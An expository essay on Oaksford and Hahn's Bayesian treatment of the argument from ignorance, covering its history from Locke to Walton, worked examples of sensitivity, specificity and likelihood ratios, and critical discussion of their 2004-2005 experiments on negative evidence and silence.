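# Oaksford and Hahn's Bayesian analysis of the argument from ignorance

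## The argument from ignorance before 2004

In an argument from ignorance, someone concludes that a claim is false because there is no evidence for it, or true because there is no evidence against it. Logic textbooks usually list it as a fallacy, an argument that seems better than it is. The psychologists Mike Oaksford and Ulrike Hahn disputed this in a series of papers that began in 2004. They argued that such arguments range from worthless to very strong, depending on probabilities, chiefly how likely the missing evidence was to turn up and how plausible the claim was beforehand. They also ran experiments to test whether people judge the arguments this way.

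In *How Convinced Should We Be by Negative Evidence?*, Hahn, Oaksford and Bayindir (2005) compare two arguments. The first, a textbook favourite, is that ghosts exist because nobody has proven that they don't. The second is that a drug is safe because no one has found any side effects. The ghost argument looks hopeless, but scientists routinely draw conclusions like the one about the drug. Both arguments infer a claim about the world from something nobody has shown, so if the drug argument is better, the reason must be something other than their shared form. A natural explanation is that people have looked for side effects with methods that could have found them, whereas nobody knows what a search capable of ruling out ghosts would involve. Oaksford and Hahn's explanation is a version of this, and some philosophers had come close to it before them.

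### From Locke to the textbooks

The term "argument from ignorance" comes from John Locke's *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1690), where it has a different meaning from the modern one. In the chapter on reason, Locke lists four sorts of argument that people use to win assent or to awe an opponent into silence. One relies on the opponent's respect for authority (*ad verecundiam*), and another on the opponent's own principles (*ad hominem*). In the *argumentum ad ignorantiam*, a disputant demands that the opponent either accept what he offers as a proof or produce a better one.

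Locke objects only to inferring that a claim is true because one person, in one debate, cannot answer it. My failure to answer another man, he argues, does not prove him right or mean that I ought to side with him "because I know not a better". He allows that my ignorance may make me readier to receive the truth, but the truth itself has to come from proofs and arguments. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Fallacies* points out that this ignorance is comparative, since the person who cannot answer may have plenty of evidence, just none that is better. Locke never calls this inference a fallacy. Hinton (2018), in *On Arguments from Ignorance*, goes further and reads the passage as a complaint about debating manners that has no bearing on inferences from missing evidence to a negative conclusion.

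That reading seems right, and Locke's fourth sort of argument, the *argumentum ad judicium*, supports it. It uses proofs drawn from "the foundations of knowledge or probability", and Locke thinks it is the only one of the four that brings real instruction. A drug trial that was likely to find any side effects but found none would arguably provide such a proof.

By the twentieth century, the definition no longer mentioned an adversary. Irving Copi's *Introduction to Logic*, whose 1961 edition explains eighteen informal fallacies, became the model for many courses. In the 1990 edition, as quoted by Hinton, Copi and Carl Cohen define the argument from ignorance as the claim that a proposition is true simply because nobody has proved it false. Hinton distinguishes this from a more modest version, in which the arguer only proposes to assume the proposition until something better is found. The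 modest version may be reasonable when the strong one is not, and critics of the argument do not always say which version they mean.

Most writers, however, condemned the argument. Cummings (2020) collects examples in *Arguing from Ignorance*. Robinson wrote in 1971 that ignorance is a good reason to suspend judgement but no reason to take a side. Toulmin and his co-authors wrote in 1984 that counting a lack of proof as a kind of evidence would trivialise the concept of evidence. In 2014, Kelley was still comparing the inference to turning brass into gold.

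Copi made one exception, for the criminal court, where the accused is innocent until proven guilty. The philosopher Gerald Massey objected that this confuses legal innocence with factual innocence. He argued that many people whom courts acquit did what the prosecution said, so if the inference is bad outside the courtroom, it is also bad inside. Wreen (2003), in *Arguments from Ignorance and the Presumption of Ignorance*, defends Copi because he claimed only that the defence may ask for a verdict of not guilty. But Wreen also notes that the exception then covers little. If the question in court is a matter of fact, such as whether the street lights were working at the time, a lack of evidence has to meet much the same standards as it would anywhere else. The exception is about what a court should do when proof is lacking, so it doesn't help with the drug example.

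### Why deductive logic cannot separate the two arguments

An argument is deductively valid if its premises cannot all be true while its conclusion is false, and validity depends only on form. The ghost argument, "nobody has proven that ghosts don't exist, so they exist", has the form "nobody has proven not-X, so X". The drug argument, "nobody has proven that the drug has side effects, so it has none", has the same form.

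A pair of arguments in Wagemans's *Conceptualizing fallacies* (2002) shows that the form is invalid: "Nobody has ever proven that God does not exist, so God exists" and "Nobody has ever proven that God exists, so God does not exist." An agnostic will accept both premises, but the conclusions contradict each other, which could not happen if the form were valid. But this demonstration counts against every argument of the form, including the one about the drug.

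The drug argument becomes logically valid with an extra premise. If the drug had side effects, the trials would have found them; the trials found none, so it has none. This is *modus tollens* (if P then Q; not Q; therefore not P). The same form gives a valid argument for ghosts. If there were no ghosts, somebody would have proven it by now; nobody has, so there are ghosts. The difference between the two arguments now lies in the added premise, which is believable for the drug and absurd for ghosts, and logic can't determine how believable a premise is. Hahn and Oaksford (2006) make a related criticism in *A Normative Theory of Argument Strength*, that the logical standard tends to give all-or-none verdicts, while arguments with the same structure vary by degrees.

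The Australian philosopher and computer scientist Charles Hamblin had already criticized the textbooks in *Fallacies* (1970), the first book-length study of the subject in modern times. He called the usual textbook chapter "the standard treatment" and described it as "as debased, worn-out and dogmatic a treatment as could be imagined". He thought it was bound to tradition yet got the history wrong, and had almost no connection with the rest of modern logic. The standard definition of a fallacy, as Hamblin reports it, is an argument that seems valid but is not. Applied strictly, this would make any persuasive argument that falls short of deductive proof a fallacy, including most good scientific arguments. The treatment of the argument from ignorance shows the problem. Textbooks banned the argument in general, gave a silly example about ghosts, and made an exception for courts without deriving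 it from the ban or any other principle. Hamblin proposed widening logic to include the dialogues in which people argue and the rules those dialogues follow.

### Walton's timetable and the rules of discussion

Douglas Walton (1992), in *Nonfallacious Arguments from Ignorance*, held that some arguments from ignorance are sound. Suppose a traveller wants to know whether the 13:00 train from King's Cross in London to Newcastle stops at Hatfield. The timetable lists the train's stops, and Hatfield is not among them. The traveller can reasonably conclude that the train does not stop there.

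The inference works because a timetable is supposed to list every stop. Walton calls this epistemic closure, meaning that the record is complete, so what is true would appear in it. He saw a parallel with negation as failure, a procedure in computer science in which a program treats a proposition as false when it cannot derive it from its database. Cummings uses a similar train example and splits the requirement in two. The record must contain everything relevant, and somebody must have searched it properly. A timetable that is old or has pages missing is incomplete. A traveller who skims half the column of a complete timetable has not searched it properly and still knows very little.

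Complete information is harder to find outside railway stations. Cummings cites the early months of the British epidemic of BSE, a brain disease of cattle, when the public heard that it could keep eating beef because there was no evidence that the disease passed to humans. Diseases of this type incubate for years, so evidence of transmission could not have existed yet even if BSE did pass to humans. The lack of evidence therefore showed nothing about whether it did.

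Cummings also imagines a panel of experts reviewing a drug trial with 10,000 patients in five countries, and says the conclusion that the drug is harmless is warranted in the same way as the conclusion about the train. It probably is warranted, but less strongly, because a trial of that size can easily miss a reaction that affects one patient in 50,000. The premise "If the drug were harmful, the trial would have shown it" is therefore only probably true, so *modus tollens* no longer guarantees the conclusion, and one needs a way to measure how much support remains. Walton's train example avoids this problem because timetables are nearly complete.

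Walton also applied the label "argument from ignorance" to a different kind of case, such as reasoning that a gun should be handled as though it were loaded when you do not know whether it is. Hinton rightly objects that people who reason this way infer only that the gun might be loaded, and so take care. Wagemans finds the same division among Walton's other examples. Some arguments are acceptable because we know that evidence would have turned up if the claim were true, others because a mistake would have bad consequences, and Walton gives no rule for when to apply each test. Only the first test concerns what to believe, which is the question Oaksford and Hahn address.

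The Dutch scholars Frans van Eemeren and Rob Grootendorst developed a rival account, called pragma-dialectics, that is closer to Hamblin's proposal. They define a fallacy as any breach of the ten rules of an ideal critical discussion, in which two parties try to settle a difference of opinion. The rule for ending the discussion requires a party who fails to defend a standpoint to withdraw it, and the other party to withdraw their doubt if the defence succeeds. In their view, someone who argues from ignorance doubts a standpoint, sees the other side fail to defend it, and then declares the opposite standpoint true. They call this "absolutizing the failure of a defense". The doubter takes up a new standpoint without accepting the burden of proof for it (the duty to give reasons for a claim when challenged), and overlooks that a discussion may end with neither standpoint established.

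Van Eemeren and Grootendorst hold that every genuine argument from ignorance is a fallacy, and they deny that the reasonable cases are arguments from ignorance. On their account, an acquittal means only that nobody has proven guilt, and a hypothesis that survives an attempt to refute it is only unrefuted so far. Wagemans observes that their verdicts on particular cases mostly agree with Walton's, but the disagreement is about more than words. For example, a patient who takes a drug wants to know that it is safe, and "nobody has proven it unsafe" would be equally true of a drug that no one had tested.

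Hahn and colleagues make the related objection that rules of discussion do not account for how much evidence supports an argument. Two people can argue about two drugs in the same kind of conversation without breaking any rules, yet one argument can be far stronger than the other because more evidence supports it. Hahn and Oaksford still think a good discussion needs such rules. In their later work, how far the burden of proof can explain why the ghost argument is bad became a separate dispute.

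### The probability needed for what follows

Oaksford and Hahn offer a measure of how much evidence should change a person's belief. They treat probabilities as degrees of belief, from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). The *prior*, P(H), is the probability a person gives a hypothesis H before learning a piece of evidence e. The *posterior*, P(H | e), is the probability they give it afterwards, where the upright bar means "given".

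The remaining terms come from medical testing. Let H be the hypothesis that a patient has a certain disease. The test's *sensitivity*, s, is the probability of a positive result if H is true. Its *specificity*, c, is the probability of a negative result if H is false (Oaksford and Hahn call this "selectivity"). A healthy patient therefore gets a false positive with probability 1 − c. Increasing either sensitivity or specificity usually reduces the other. For example, if a laboratory requires a stronger reaction before it reports a positive, specificity rises and sensitivity falls.

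Bayes' theorem connects these quantities. The posterior of H is

P(H | e) = P(e | H) × P(H) / P(e),

and the posterior of not-H has the same form, with not-H in place of H. Dividing one equation by the other cancels P(e) and leaves the theorem in odds form:

P(H | e) / P(not-H | e) = [P(H) / P(not-H)] × [P(e | H) / P(e | not-H)].

The odds on a hypothesis are its probability divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 1/10 means odds of 1 to 9. The left side of the equation is the posterior odds. The right side multiplies the prior odds by the *likelihood ratio*, which is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. The evidence raises the odds if this ratio is above 1, lowers them if it is below 1, and leaves them unchanged if it is exactly 1. For a positive test result, the ratio is s / (1 − c).

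Suppose one patient in ten has the disease, and the test has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.8. The likelihood ratio of a positive result is 0.9 / 0.2 = 4.5. The prior odds of disease are 1 to 9, and multiplying by 4.5 gives 4.5 to 9, or 1 to 2, so the posterior probability is 1/3. Counting patients gives the same answer. Of 1,000 patients, 100 are ill, and 90 of them test positive. Of the 900 who are healthy, 180 test positive, so 90 of the 270 patients with positive results are ill. Even though the test is fairly good, a patient who tests positive is still more likely to be healthy than ill, because the disease is uncommon.

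If the doctor had already thought illness as likely as not, the prior odds would have been 1 to 1, and the same result would have raised the probability to 4.5/5.5, or about 82 per cent. So two people who agree on everything about the test can reasonably assign very different probabilities to illness if their priors differ.

Hahn and Oaksford call the posterior after a positive result, 1/3 for the first patient, *positive test validity*. *Negative test validity* is the probability that the hypothesis is false given a negative result. On their analysis, a drug trial that finds no side effects is a negative result.

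## 2004 and 2005: negative evidence as a test result

In *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance*, Oaksford and Hahn (2004) applied these terms to the drug example. The hypothesis is that the drug is toxic, with prior probability p. A positive result is a trial in which a toxic effect appears. The sensitivity s is the probability of a positive result if the drug is toxic, and the specificity c is the probability of a negative result if it is safe.

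The positive argument is "The drug is toxic, because the trial found a toxic effect." Its strength is the positive test validity:

P(toxic | positive) = sp / [sp + (1 − c)(1 − p)].

The argument from ignorance is "The drug is not toxic, because the trial found no toxic effect." Its strength is the negative test validity:

P(not toxic | negative) = c(1 − p) / [c(1 − p) + (1 − s)p].

In the second formula, c(1 − p) is the probability that the drug is safe and the trial finds nothing. The denominator adds (1 − s)p, the probability that the drug is toxic and the trial misses it. If the trial never misses a toxic drug, s is 1, so the added term is 0 and the argument reaches its maximum strength of 1. This is the *modus tollens* version of the drug argument, and Hahn and Oaksford use the term "legitimate test" for a test in which a toxic drug would produce toxic effects.

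Real trials miss some toxic drugs, which weakens the evidence from a negative result. Suppose p is 0.5 and the specificity, c, is 0.98. If the trial catches 90 per cent of toxic drugs, a drug that tests negative has a 0.91 probability of being safe. If it catches only 20 per cent, the probability is 0.55. Specificity matters much less here, since lowering it from 0.98 to 0.80 in the better trial only reduces the probability from 0.91 to 0.89. So the strength of an argument from ignorance depends mainly on whether the search would have found the thing if it were there.

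### When finding nothing is evidence

A negative result multiplies the odds of toxicity by (1 − s)/c. It lowers the probability of toxicity when this number is below 1, which happens exactly when s + c > 1. This condition is equivalent to s > 1 − c, which means that positive results are more common for toxic drugs than for safe ones. So if a positive result would be even slight evidence of toxicity, a negative result must be evidence against it.

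The condition is easy to meet. A trial that misses four in five toxic drugs still meets it if it wrongly flags fewer than one in five safe drugs. A laboratory that ignored its samples and reported a random fifth of them as positive would not meet it. Its sensitivity would be 0.2 and its specificity 0.8, which add up to exactly 1, so a negative result would not change the odds that a drug is toxic.

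This bears on the popular motto that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence. Stephens (2011), in *A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning*, quotes Donald Rumsfeld, then US Secretary of Defense, who used it in 2002 about the failure of United Nations inspectors to find weapons of mass destruction in Iraq. The astronomer Carl Sagan used it about intelligent life on other planets. Stephens argues that the motto is false whenever three conditions hold:

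- The searcher is not already certain that the thing exists.
- The evidence they look for is more probable if the thing exists than if it does not, which is the same requirement as s + c > 1.
- They take account of everything else they know.

Stephens illustrates the last condition with bear tracks. Clean snow around a cabin is normally evidence that no bear has visited. But if a friend staying at the cabin always covers up bear tracks, the snow will be clean whether or not a bear came, so it isn't evidence either way. Seeing no tracks also isn't evidence if the owner never looks outside, since they would see none in either case. Similarly, a drug's clean record isn't evidence that it is safe if no one has tested it.

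Stephens adds that this reasoning shows only which way belief should move, not how far, and the change can be tiny. If a search had a one-in-a-thousand chance of detecting alien life that exists, and never raised a false alarm, finding nothing would multiply the odds of such life by 0.999. Strictly speaking, that is evidence of absence, but it is so weak that Sagan could fairly have ignored it.

Hahn and Oaksford explain the ghost argument in the same terms. People think their tests are poor at detecting ghosts, and they find ghosts improbable to begin with. The argument infers that ghosts exist from the lack of proof that they don't. Few people would expect a search for such proof to succeed even if there were no ghosts, so its failure leaves the odds that ghosts exist about as low as before. Oaksford and Hahn therefore call the textbook examples "not unsound but simply weak".

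### Comparing the positive and the negative argument

Most people would find an observed toxic effect more convincing than a trial that found none. To see when the model agrees, turn both strengths into odds. After a positive result, the odds of toxicity are sp / [(1 − c)(1 − p)]. After a negative result, the odds of safety are c(1 − p) / [(1 − s)p]. Multiplying out, the positive argument is the stronger one when

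p²s(1 − s) > (1 − p)²c(1 − c).

If p is 0.5, the terms in p cancel and leave s(1 − s) > c(1 − c). For any test with s + c above 1, this holds exactly when specificity is higher than sensitivity. Oaksford and Hahn argued that this is true of a variety of clinical and psychological tests, so positive arguments are usually stronger. But if a test identified toxic drugs more reliably than safe ones, the negative argument would be stronger.

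The prior can also reverse the order. The table shows a test with a sensitivity of 0.7 and a specificity of 0.9.

| Prior probability that the drug is toxic | Probability that it is toxic after a positive result | Probability that it is safe after a negative result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.875 (up from 0.5) | 0.75 (up from 0.5) |
| 0.1 | 0.44 (up from 0.1) | 0.96 (up from 0.9) |

With this test, the order switches at a prior of about 0.40. Below that, the argument from ignorance has the higher posterior.

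When p is 0.1, the negative result raises the probability of safety by six percentage points, from 0.90 to 0.96, while a positive result would raise the probability of toxicity by 34. It would be odd to conclude that the negative result is the better evidence. A negative result from the laboratory that reports positives at random would leave the probability of safety at 0.90, but by the 2004 measure this worthless argument would still be twice as strong as the positive argument from a real test.

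A negative result changes belief so little in this case because people already expected it. When p is 0.1, about 84 trials in 100 come out negative and 16 positive. The average probability of toxicity after the test must still be 0.1, so each of the many negative results lowers it slightly, while each of the few positive results raises it a lot.

One alternative is to measure an argument by how far it should move a person's belief, as *A Bayesian Agent-Based Framework for Argument Exchange Across Networks* (2023) does. The likelihood ratio is a convenient measure because it leaves out the prior. For the test in the table, a positive result multiplies the odds of toxicity by 0.7/0.1 = 7, and a negative result multiplies the odds of safety by 0.9/0.3 = 3. By this measure, the positive argument is stronger at every prior. In general, the positive result has the larger ratio when s(1 − s) > c(1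 − c), which is the 2004 condition with p set to 0.5.

Stephens points out that Bayesians disagree about the best measure of support. Karaslaan, Hohenberger and colleagues (2018) still use the posterior to measure argument strength in *Cross-Cultural Differences in Informal Argumentation*. The posterior is the right number for a patient deciding whether to take the drug, but the likelihood ratio seems better for judging what the trial contributed to that decision.

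### Many tests and a shared blind spot

Repeated negative results from a weak test can be convincing evidence that a drug is safe. If the prior probability of safety is 0.5 and a trial has a sensitivity of 0.2 and a specificity of 0.98, one negative result multiplies the odds of safety by 0.98/0.8 = 1.225, which raises the probability to 0.55. Each further negative result multiplies the odds by the same factor if the trials are independent, meaning that, whether the drug is toxic or safe, an error in one trial does not change the chance of an error in the next. After ten negative results, the probability of safety is 0.88. After 50, the odds are about 25,500 to 1, and the probability is above 0.9999.

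Independence is a strong assumption. Suppose, as an invented example, that 10 per cent of toxic drugs have effects that none of the 50 trials could detect, perhaps because the harm appears after ten years and every trial lasts six months. In the trials, these drugs produce positive results only as often as safe ones do. Of every 100 drugs, 50 are safe, 45 are detectably toxic, and five are toxic but undetectable by the trials. Enough negative results will rule out almost all of the 45, but they can never distinguish the five from the 50. The probability of safety therefore cannot rise above 50/55, or about 0.91.

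Twenty trials bring the probability to about 0.90, and the other 30 add roughly one percentage point. One negative result from a ten-year study would add more, raising the probability from 0.91 to 0.95 if the study detected half of the hidden effects and had the same specificity as the other trials. The early evidence on BSE had the same limitation because the disease has a long incubation period.

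Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues worked out a similar case with positive evidence in *Too good to be true* (2016). They assumed that one police line-up in a hundred is biased, so that each witness picks the suspect 90 per cent of the time, whether or not the suspect is guilty. If the probability of guilt starts at 50 per cent, no number of unanimous witnesses can raise it to 95 per cent, and after the first few witnesses it falls. In a fair line-up, witnesses would pick a guilty suspect only about half the time, so a long unanimous run suggests the line-up was biased.

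In the drug illustration, the probability levels off instead of falling because the hidden toxic drugs produce the same results as safe ones. A jammed instrument that never registered anything would be more like the line-up. Safe drugs should occasionally set off a false alarm, so a very long run without one would start to suggest that the instrument was jammed.

### The two experiments

Oaksford and Hahn also tested whether people's judgements vary as the model predicts. Their 2004 experiment used short invented dialogues on two topics, one of them whether a drug has side effects. Each argument was either positive or negative and rested on either one test or 50. The character hearing it first stated a weak or strong belief in the conclusion, for example "I weakly believe that this drug has no side effects." Hahn and colleagues report that, as the model predicts, participants found positive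 arguments more convincing than negative ones and responded to both the amount of evidence and the character's prior belief.

In these dialogues, the prior is the character's initial degree of belief in the conclusion being argued for. In the negative version, the character already leans towards thinking that the drug has no side effects. The positive and negative arguments therefore start from the same prior, and the reversal in the table does not arise. The model then predicts that the positive argument will be stronger if specificity is higher than sensitivity, whatever the prior.

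Hahn and colleagues had doubts about these materials. The contrast between one study and 50 seemed impossible to ignore, the stilted phrase "I weakly believe" might draw attention to itself, and there were only two topics. For the first experiment in their 2005 paper, they wrote new dialogues on four topics: the privatisation of public transport, the dangers of cloning technology, the effectiveness of international environmental laws, and whether nature or nurture matters more in learning a language.

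In the transport dialogue, Adam says he is "fairly convinced" that privatisation is beneficial, or in other versions that he "sort of" believes it. Brenda tells him he can be certain, citing either a newspaper interview with members of a non-governmental research body or a television interview with passers-by in the street. In other versions, the conclusion is that privatisation is not beneficial. Seventy-three students and staff at Cardiff University, most of them women, each read all 32 dialogues and rated how convinced Adam should now be, from 0 (not convinced at all) to 10 (totally convinced).

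The reliability of the source had by far the largest effect. Arguments from the more reliable source had a mean rating of 5.58, against 3.21 for the less reliable one. Positive arguments averaged 4.53 and negative ones 4.27. The mean was 4.47 when Adam began with the stronger belief and 4.32 when he began with the weaker one. All three differences were statistically significant and in the direction the model predicts, but the last two were only 0.26 and 0.15 points on a ten-point scale. Ratings also varied with the topic.

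Small effects do not contradict the model. "Fairly convinced" and "sort of believe" may stand for similar probabilities, and people who think a source's sensitivity and specificity are nearly equal should find positive and negative arguments about equally convincing. But the model could have accommodated large effects just as easily, because nobody had fixed the probabilities in advance. The purpose of the experiment was also easy to guess, because each participant read eight versions of the same conversation in which little changed except the source, Adam's starting belief and the word "not".

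The large effect of the source is weaker evidence about arguments from ignorance than it seems. Karaslaan and colleagues model reliability by assuming that an unreliable source is equally likely to give an argument whether its conclusion is true or false. A wholly unreliable source therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should not change anyone's mind. If a source has a sensitivity of 0.7 and a specificity of 0.9 when reliable, its positive report has a ratio of 7 when it is certain to be reliable, but only 0.6/0.3 = 2 when there is a 50% chance that it is. Reliability thus changes sensitivity and specificity together, for both positive and negative reports. An argument from ignorance depends chiefly on sensitivity, which the 2005 experiment never varied by itself. Its participants may have trusted researchers more than passers-by, which would be sensible for any kind of argument.

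The exact wording of the negative dialogues is also unclear, because Hahn and colleagues print only the affirmative version in full and describe the negative ones as arguing that privatisation is not beneficial. If the researchers in the negative version said that privatisation is not beneficial, Brenda was passing on testimony for a negative claim, rather than reporting that a search had found no benefit or arguing from a source's silence. The 2004 dialogues about side effects are closer to the textbook argument from ignorance.

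### Fitting the model, and simpler rules

In a later review, *Rational argument, rational inference*, Hahn, Harris and Oaksford plot the mean ratings from the 2005 experiment alongside the values from a Bayesian model with constrained parameters, but give no measure of fit. A match of this kind shows that some set of probabilities would produce roughly the observed ratings. They present it as a demonstration that the responses are compatible with the model, and say that the most stringent test requires quantitative predictions made in advance.

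The ratings are also hard to read as probabilities. In every dialogue, Adam starts out at least inclined to believe the conclusion, which should mean a probability above 0.5, and then hears an argument in its favour. Even if the source is wholly unreliable, his confidence should not fall. Yet the mean rating was 3.21 out of 10 when the source was less reliable. Either participants thought a poor argument should make Adam less confident, or they were rating something other than a probability, perhaps how good Brenda's argument was.

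A much simpler rule that doesn't combine any odds would predict the same three differences. A participant could start from the confidence Adam expresses, add a couple of points for a good source and subtract a fraction of a point for a negative conclusion. *A study of argumentation in Turkish within a Bayesian reasoning framework*, a dissertation that repeated the experiment, lists significant effects of prior belief, reliability and topic but none of polarity, so the rule may not need the deduction for a negative conclusion.

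The rules differ in how they combine the factors. In the Bayesian model, evidence with a likelihood ratio of 4 raises a probability of 0.5 to 0.8, but raises 0.9 only to 0.97. The adding rule gives the same increase in both cases. The 2004 paper had derived interactions of this kind between prior belief, polarity and evidence, but in 2005 Hahn and colleagues left them for more detailed modelling. The three main differences cannot distinguish between the rules.

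People might instead average what they already believe with what they hear. *Rational argument, rational inference* reports that an averaging model did much worse than the Bayesian one in a 2009 experiment by Harris and Hahn, where the Bayesian model predicted 91 per cent of the variance in people's judgements. Participants judged where on a city map a body was likely to be, using the areas that two or three witnesses had marked. The shaded squares on the map, together with an example showing how far the police trusted the witnesses, gave participants the probabilities they needed. In the privatisation dialogues, participants had to supply their own probabilities, and the experimenters did not ask what these were.

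## 2005 to 2007: silence, complete records and the charge of fallacy

The drug argument goes from a lack of proof that a side effect exists to the conclusion that it doesn't, while the ghost argument goes from a lack of proof that ghosts don't exist to the conclusion that they do. Hahn and colleagues noticed that their earlier examples, including all those in their experiments, arguably followed the drug pattern. A critic could accept the whole 2004 analysis and still hold that the real fallacy is concluding that something exists because no one has proved that it doesn't.

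One reason to distrust that move is that "nobody has said that not-p" does not entail p in classical logic, whereas "it is false that not-p" does. Hahn and colleagues give the example of someone who protests, "I didn't say you were rude," which is true if he said the opposite, but also if he never mentioned rudeness.

### Yes, no and no report

Their answer was to allow a source three responses instead of two. Asked about a hypothesis, a source may say yes, say no, or give no report (N), as when a database search finds nothing on the subject. Harris, Corner and Hahn (2009), in *Damned by Faint Praise*, set out this treatment and credit it to the 2005 paper and to Hahn and Oaksford (2007), in *The rationality of informal argumentation*, a longer paper that also covers circular and slippery slope arguments. If the hypothesis H is true, the three probabilities add up to 1:

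P(yes | H) + P(no | H) + P(N | H) = 1.

The same holds if H is false, though the individual probabilities may differ. Varying P(N) allows epistemic closure to come in degrees. Harris and colleagues give the example of a lost red sock. Someone who has searched the whole house can be certain that it is lost, while someone who has searched only the most likely places, such as the drawer and the washing machine, can still be fairly certain.

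Hahn and colleagues imagine a staff picnic to show that closure can also support a positive conclusion. You ask the organiser whether Smith is coming and hear that "Smith hasn't said that he's not coming." You learn nothing from this if nobody has replied to the invitation yet, but if everybody has replied, Smith must have said yes. Between these extremes, your confidence that he is coming should grow with the number of replies.

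Hahn and colleagues give no numbers, but they are easy to supply. Suppose that Smith is as likely to come as not, that a proportion r of the staff have replied truthfully, and that whether people reply has nothing to do with whether they are coming. If Smith is coming, he certainly hasn't said that he isn't. If he is not coming, he has failed to say so only if he hasn't replied, which has probability 1 − r. The probability that he is coming is therefore

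0.5 / [0.5 + 0.5(1 − r)] = 1/(2 − r).

The probability of the conclusion is 0.5 when nobody has replied, 0.67 when half the staff have, and 0.91 when nine in ten have. So an argument from a missing denial to a positive conclusion can be strong.

The argument gets its strength from ruling out a refusal, however, not from Smith's silence. Suppose that 100 people are in Smith's position, 50 of them are coming, and half of each group has replied. Removing the 25 who have refused leaves 75 people, of whom 50 are coming. But if the organiser checks the inbox and finds no reply from Smith, the 25 who have accepted are ruled out too. That leaves 25 people who are coming and 25 who are not, so the probability returns to 0.5, as it would even if nine in ten of the staff had replied. In practice, a listener would probably guess that Smith hasn't replied, since an organiser who had received a yes would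 have mentioned it.

Silence is evidence only when its probability, P(N), differs between the hypotheses. Suppose the invitation had asked people to write only if they couldn't come, and that 80 per cent of those who can't come do write, as do 10 per cent of those who can. Smith's silence would then have a probability of 0.9 if he is coming and 0.2 if he is not. The likelihood ratio is 4.5, which raises the probability that he is coming from 0.5 to 0.82.

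Walton's timetable works in a similar way. It lists only the stations where a train stops. P(N) is close to 0 if the train stops at Hatfield and close to 1 if it doesn't, so a missing entry is nearly conclusive. Calling both records "closed" hides the fact that a complete set of picnic replies contains no silences to interpret, whereas silence in a complete timetable means no.

Young, Madsen and Yousefi (2023), in *The Epistemic Weight of Silence*, apply the same test to two more cases. Bertrand Russell imagined a china teapot orbiting the Sun, too small to detect from Earth. We would lack evidence against the teapot whether or not it was there, so the lack of evidence is no reason to believe in it. In the second case, someone accused of an affair says nothing. If people are at least somewhat reluctant to lie, a faithful partner is more likely to deny the accusation than an unfaithful one,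 so the silence makes the affair more probable. Harris and colleagues used this kind of reasoning to explain how a reference letter can harm a candidate by what it leaves out.

### The second experiment of 2005

Hahn and colleagues tested whether people ever accept arguments of the ghost type. They wrote arguments about four kinds of record: a library's electronic catalogue, a hospital patient's medical notes, a railway timetable, and newspaper archives that might mention a secret treaty between two countries. Each argument took one of four forms, shown here for the treaty.

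| Evidence | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| The newspaper says there is a treaty | There is a treaty |
| The newspaper does not say there is no treaty (ghost form) | There is a treaty |
| The newspaper says there is no treaty | There is no treaty |
| The newspaper does not say there is a treaty (drug form) | There is no treaty |

Reading all four versions of one topic was confusing, so Hahn and colleagues used a Latin square design to spread the versions across participants. Each of 72 Cardiff undergraduates rated four arguments, one per topic and each in a different version, so every combination of topic and version received 18 ratings.

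On every topic, participants gave higher ratings to a plain statement that the thing existed than to either argument from missing evidence. The ghost form averaged 3.36 out of 10, but in the library case it averaged 6.16, significantly higher than the drug form's 4.0. The ghost form scored lower than the drug form on two of the other topics, and the two did not differ significantly for the newspapers.

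Hahn and colleagues point out that 3.36 is significantly above zero. This shows little, since ratings could not go below zero and people may find even a worthless argument's conclusion somewhat plausible. The library result is more interesting. In the version in *Rational argument, rational inference*, the catalogue shows no loan for a book, and the conclusion is that the library has it. Catalogues usually record loans, so P(N) is much lower for a book on loan than for one on the shelf, and the argument should be fairly strong.

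Prior beliefs could also explain this result. The ghost form concludes that the book is there, and the drug form that it isn't. If students expect most library books to be on the shelf, they could prefer the ghost form's conclusion even if they thought the catalogue's silence was uninformative. Hahn and colleagues did not ask participants about their prior belief that the book was there, or about how complete they thought each record was. The experiment shows that people do not reject every argument of the ghost type, but it can't separate the effect of closure from that of prior beliefs.

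### The ghost argument in numbers

If the form is sometimes acceptable, the ghost argument must be weak for a reason other than its form. Suppose the prior probability of ghosts is 0.001 and that, if there are none, there is a 1 per cent chance that somebody would have proven it by now. If there are ghosts, nobody can have proven that there are none. The lack of disproof then has a probability of 1 if ghosts exist and 0.99 if they don't. The likelihood ratio is about 1.01, so the probability of ghosts rises only from 0.001 to about 0.00101.

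Hahn and colleagues see two weaknesses in the argument, a low prior and a poor test. The poor test seems to be what is wrong with the argument, and the low prior explains why most people also reject the conclusion. If a search had been 99 per cent likely to turn up a disproof, finding none would have multiplied the odds that ghosts exist by 100 and raised the probability to about 0.09. Ghosts would still be improbable, but the argument would have provided strong evidence. With the original search, on the other hand, a believer whose prior is 0.99 would move only to 0.9901, so almost none of that high posterior would come from the argument.

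Hinton suggests that arguments of this type are usually weak because it is easier to believe that a thing's existence would leave evidence than that its non-existence would. In his main exception, students expect a class to go ahead because they have seen no email or notice to the contrary. Their argument can be restated as "There is no evidence that our class has been cancelled." This replaces what seems to be a non-event with a cancellation, which is an event that teachers normally announce. The library argument is similar, since a book missing from the shelf has usually been borrowed, and the loan leaves a record. The non-existence of ghosts involves no event that would leave such evidence.

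### How complete must a record be?

Hinton also objects to how Oaksford and Hahn use closure. In 2004 they counted inferences from complete records as arguments from ignorance because the form is the same, but added that real records are rarely complete enough to justify them. Hinton thinks complete records, such as a signed attendance list for a class or the team line-ups on television before a match, are common. He also denies that inferences from them are arguments from ignorance. Someone who reads a full list of World Cup winners and concludes that Poland has never won isn't ignorant of anything relevant, because they know that Poland is not on the list.

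He is probably right that complete records are common. Whether to call the World Cup inference an argument from ignorance matters less, because the label doesn't affect how well the list supports the conclusion. The inference from a complete list is at the end of a scale of closure, after a series of slightly less certain inferences.

Hinton then divides incomplete records into those with known gaps, those that may have gaps, and those that nobody could ever complete. Drug safety records belong to the last group, because a complete record would have to include every future patient. He argues that the strength of an argument from ignorance depends partly on the kind of gap in the record, and that an argument from a record with known gaps looks very weak. If any year on the World Cup list were blank, he thinks we would probably not accept even a tentative conclusion that Poland had never won.

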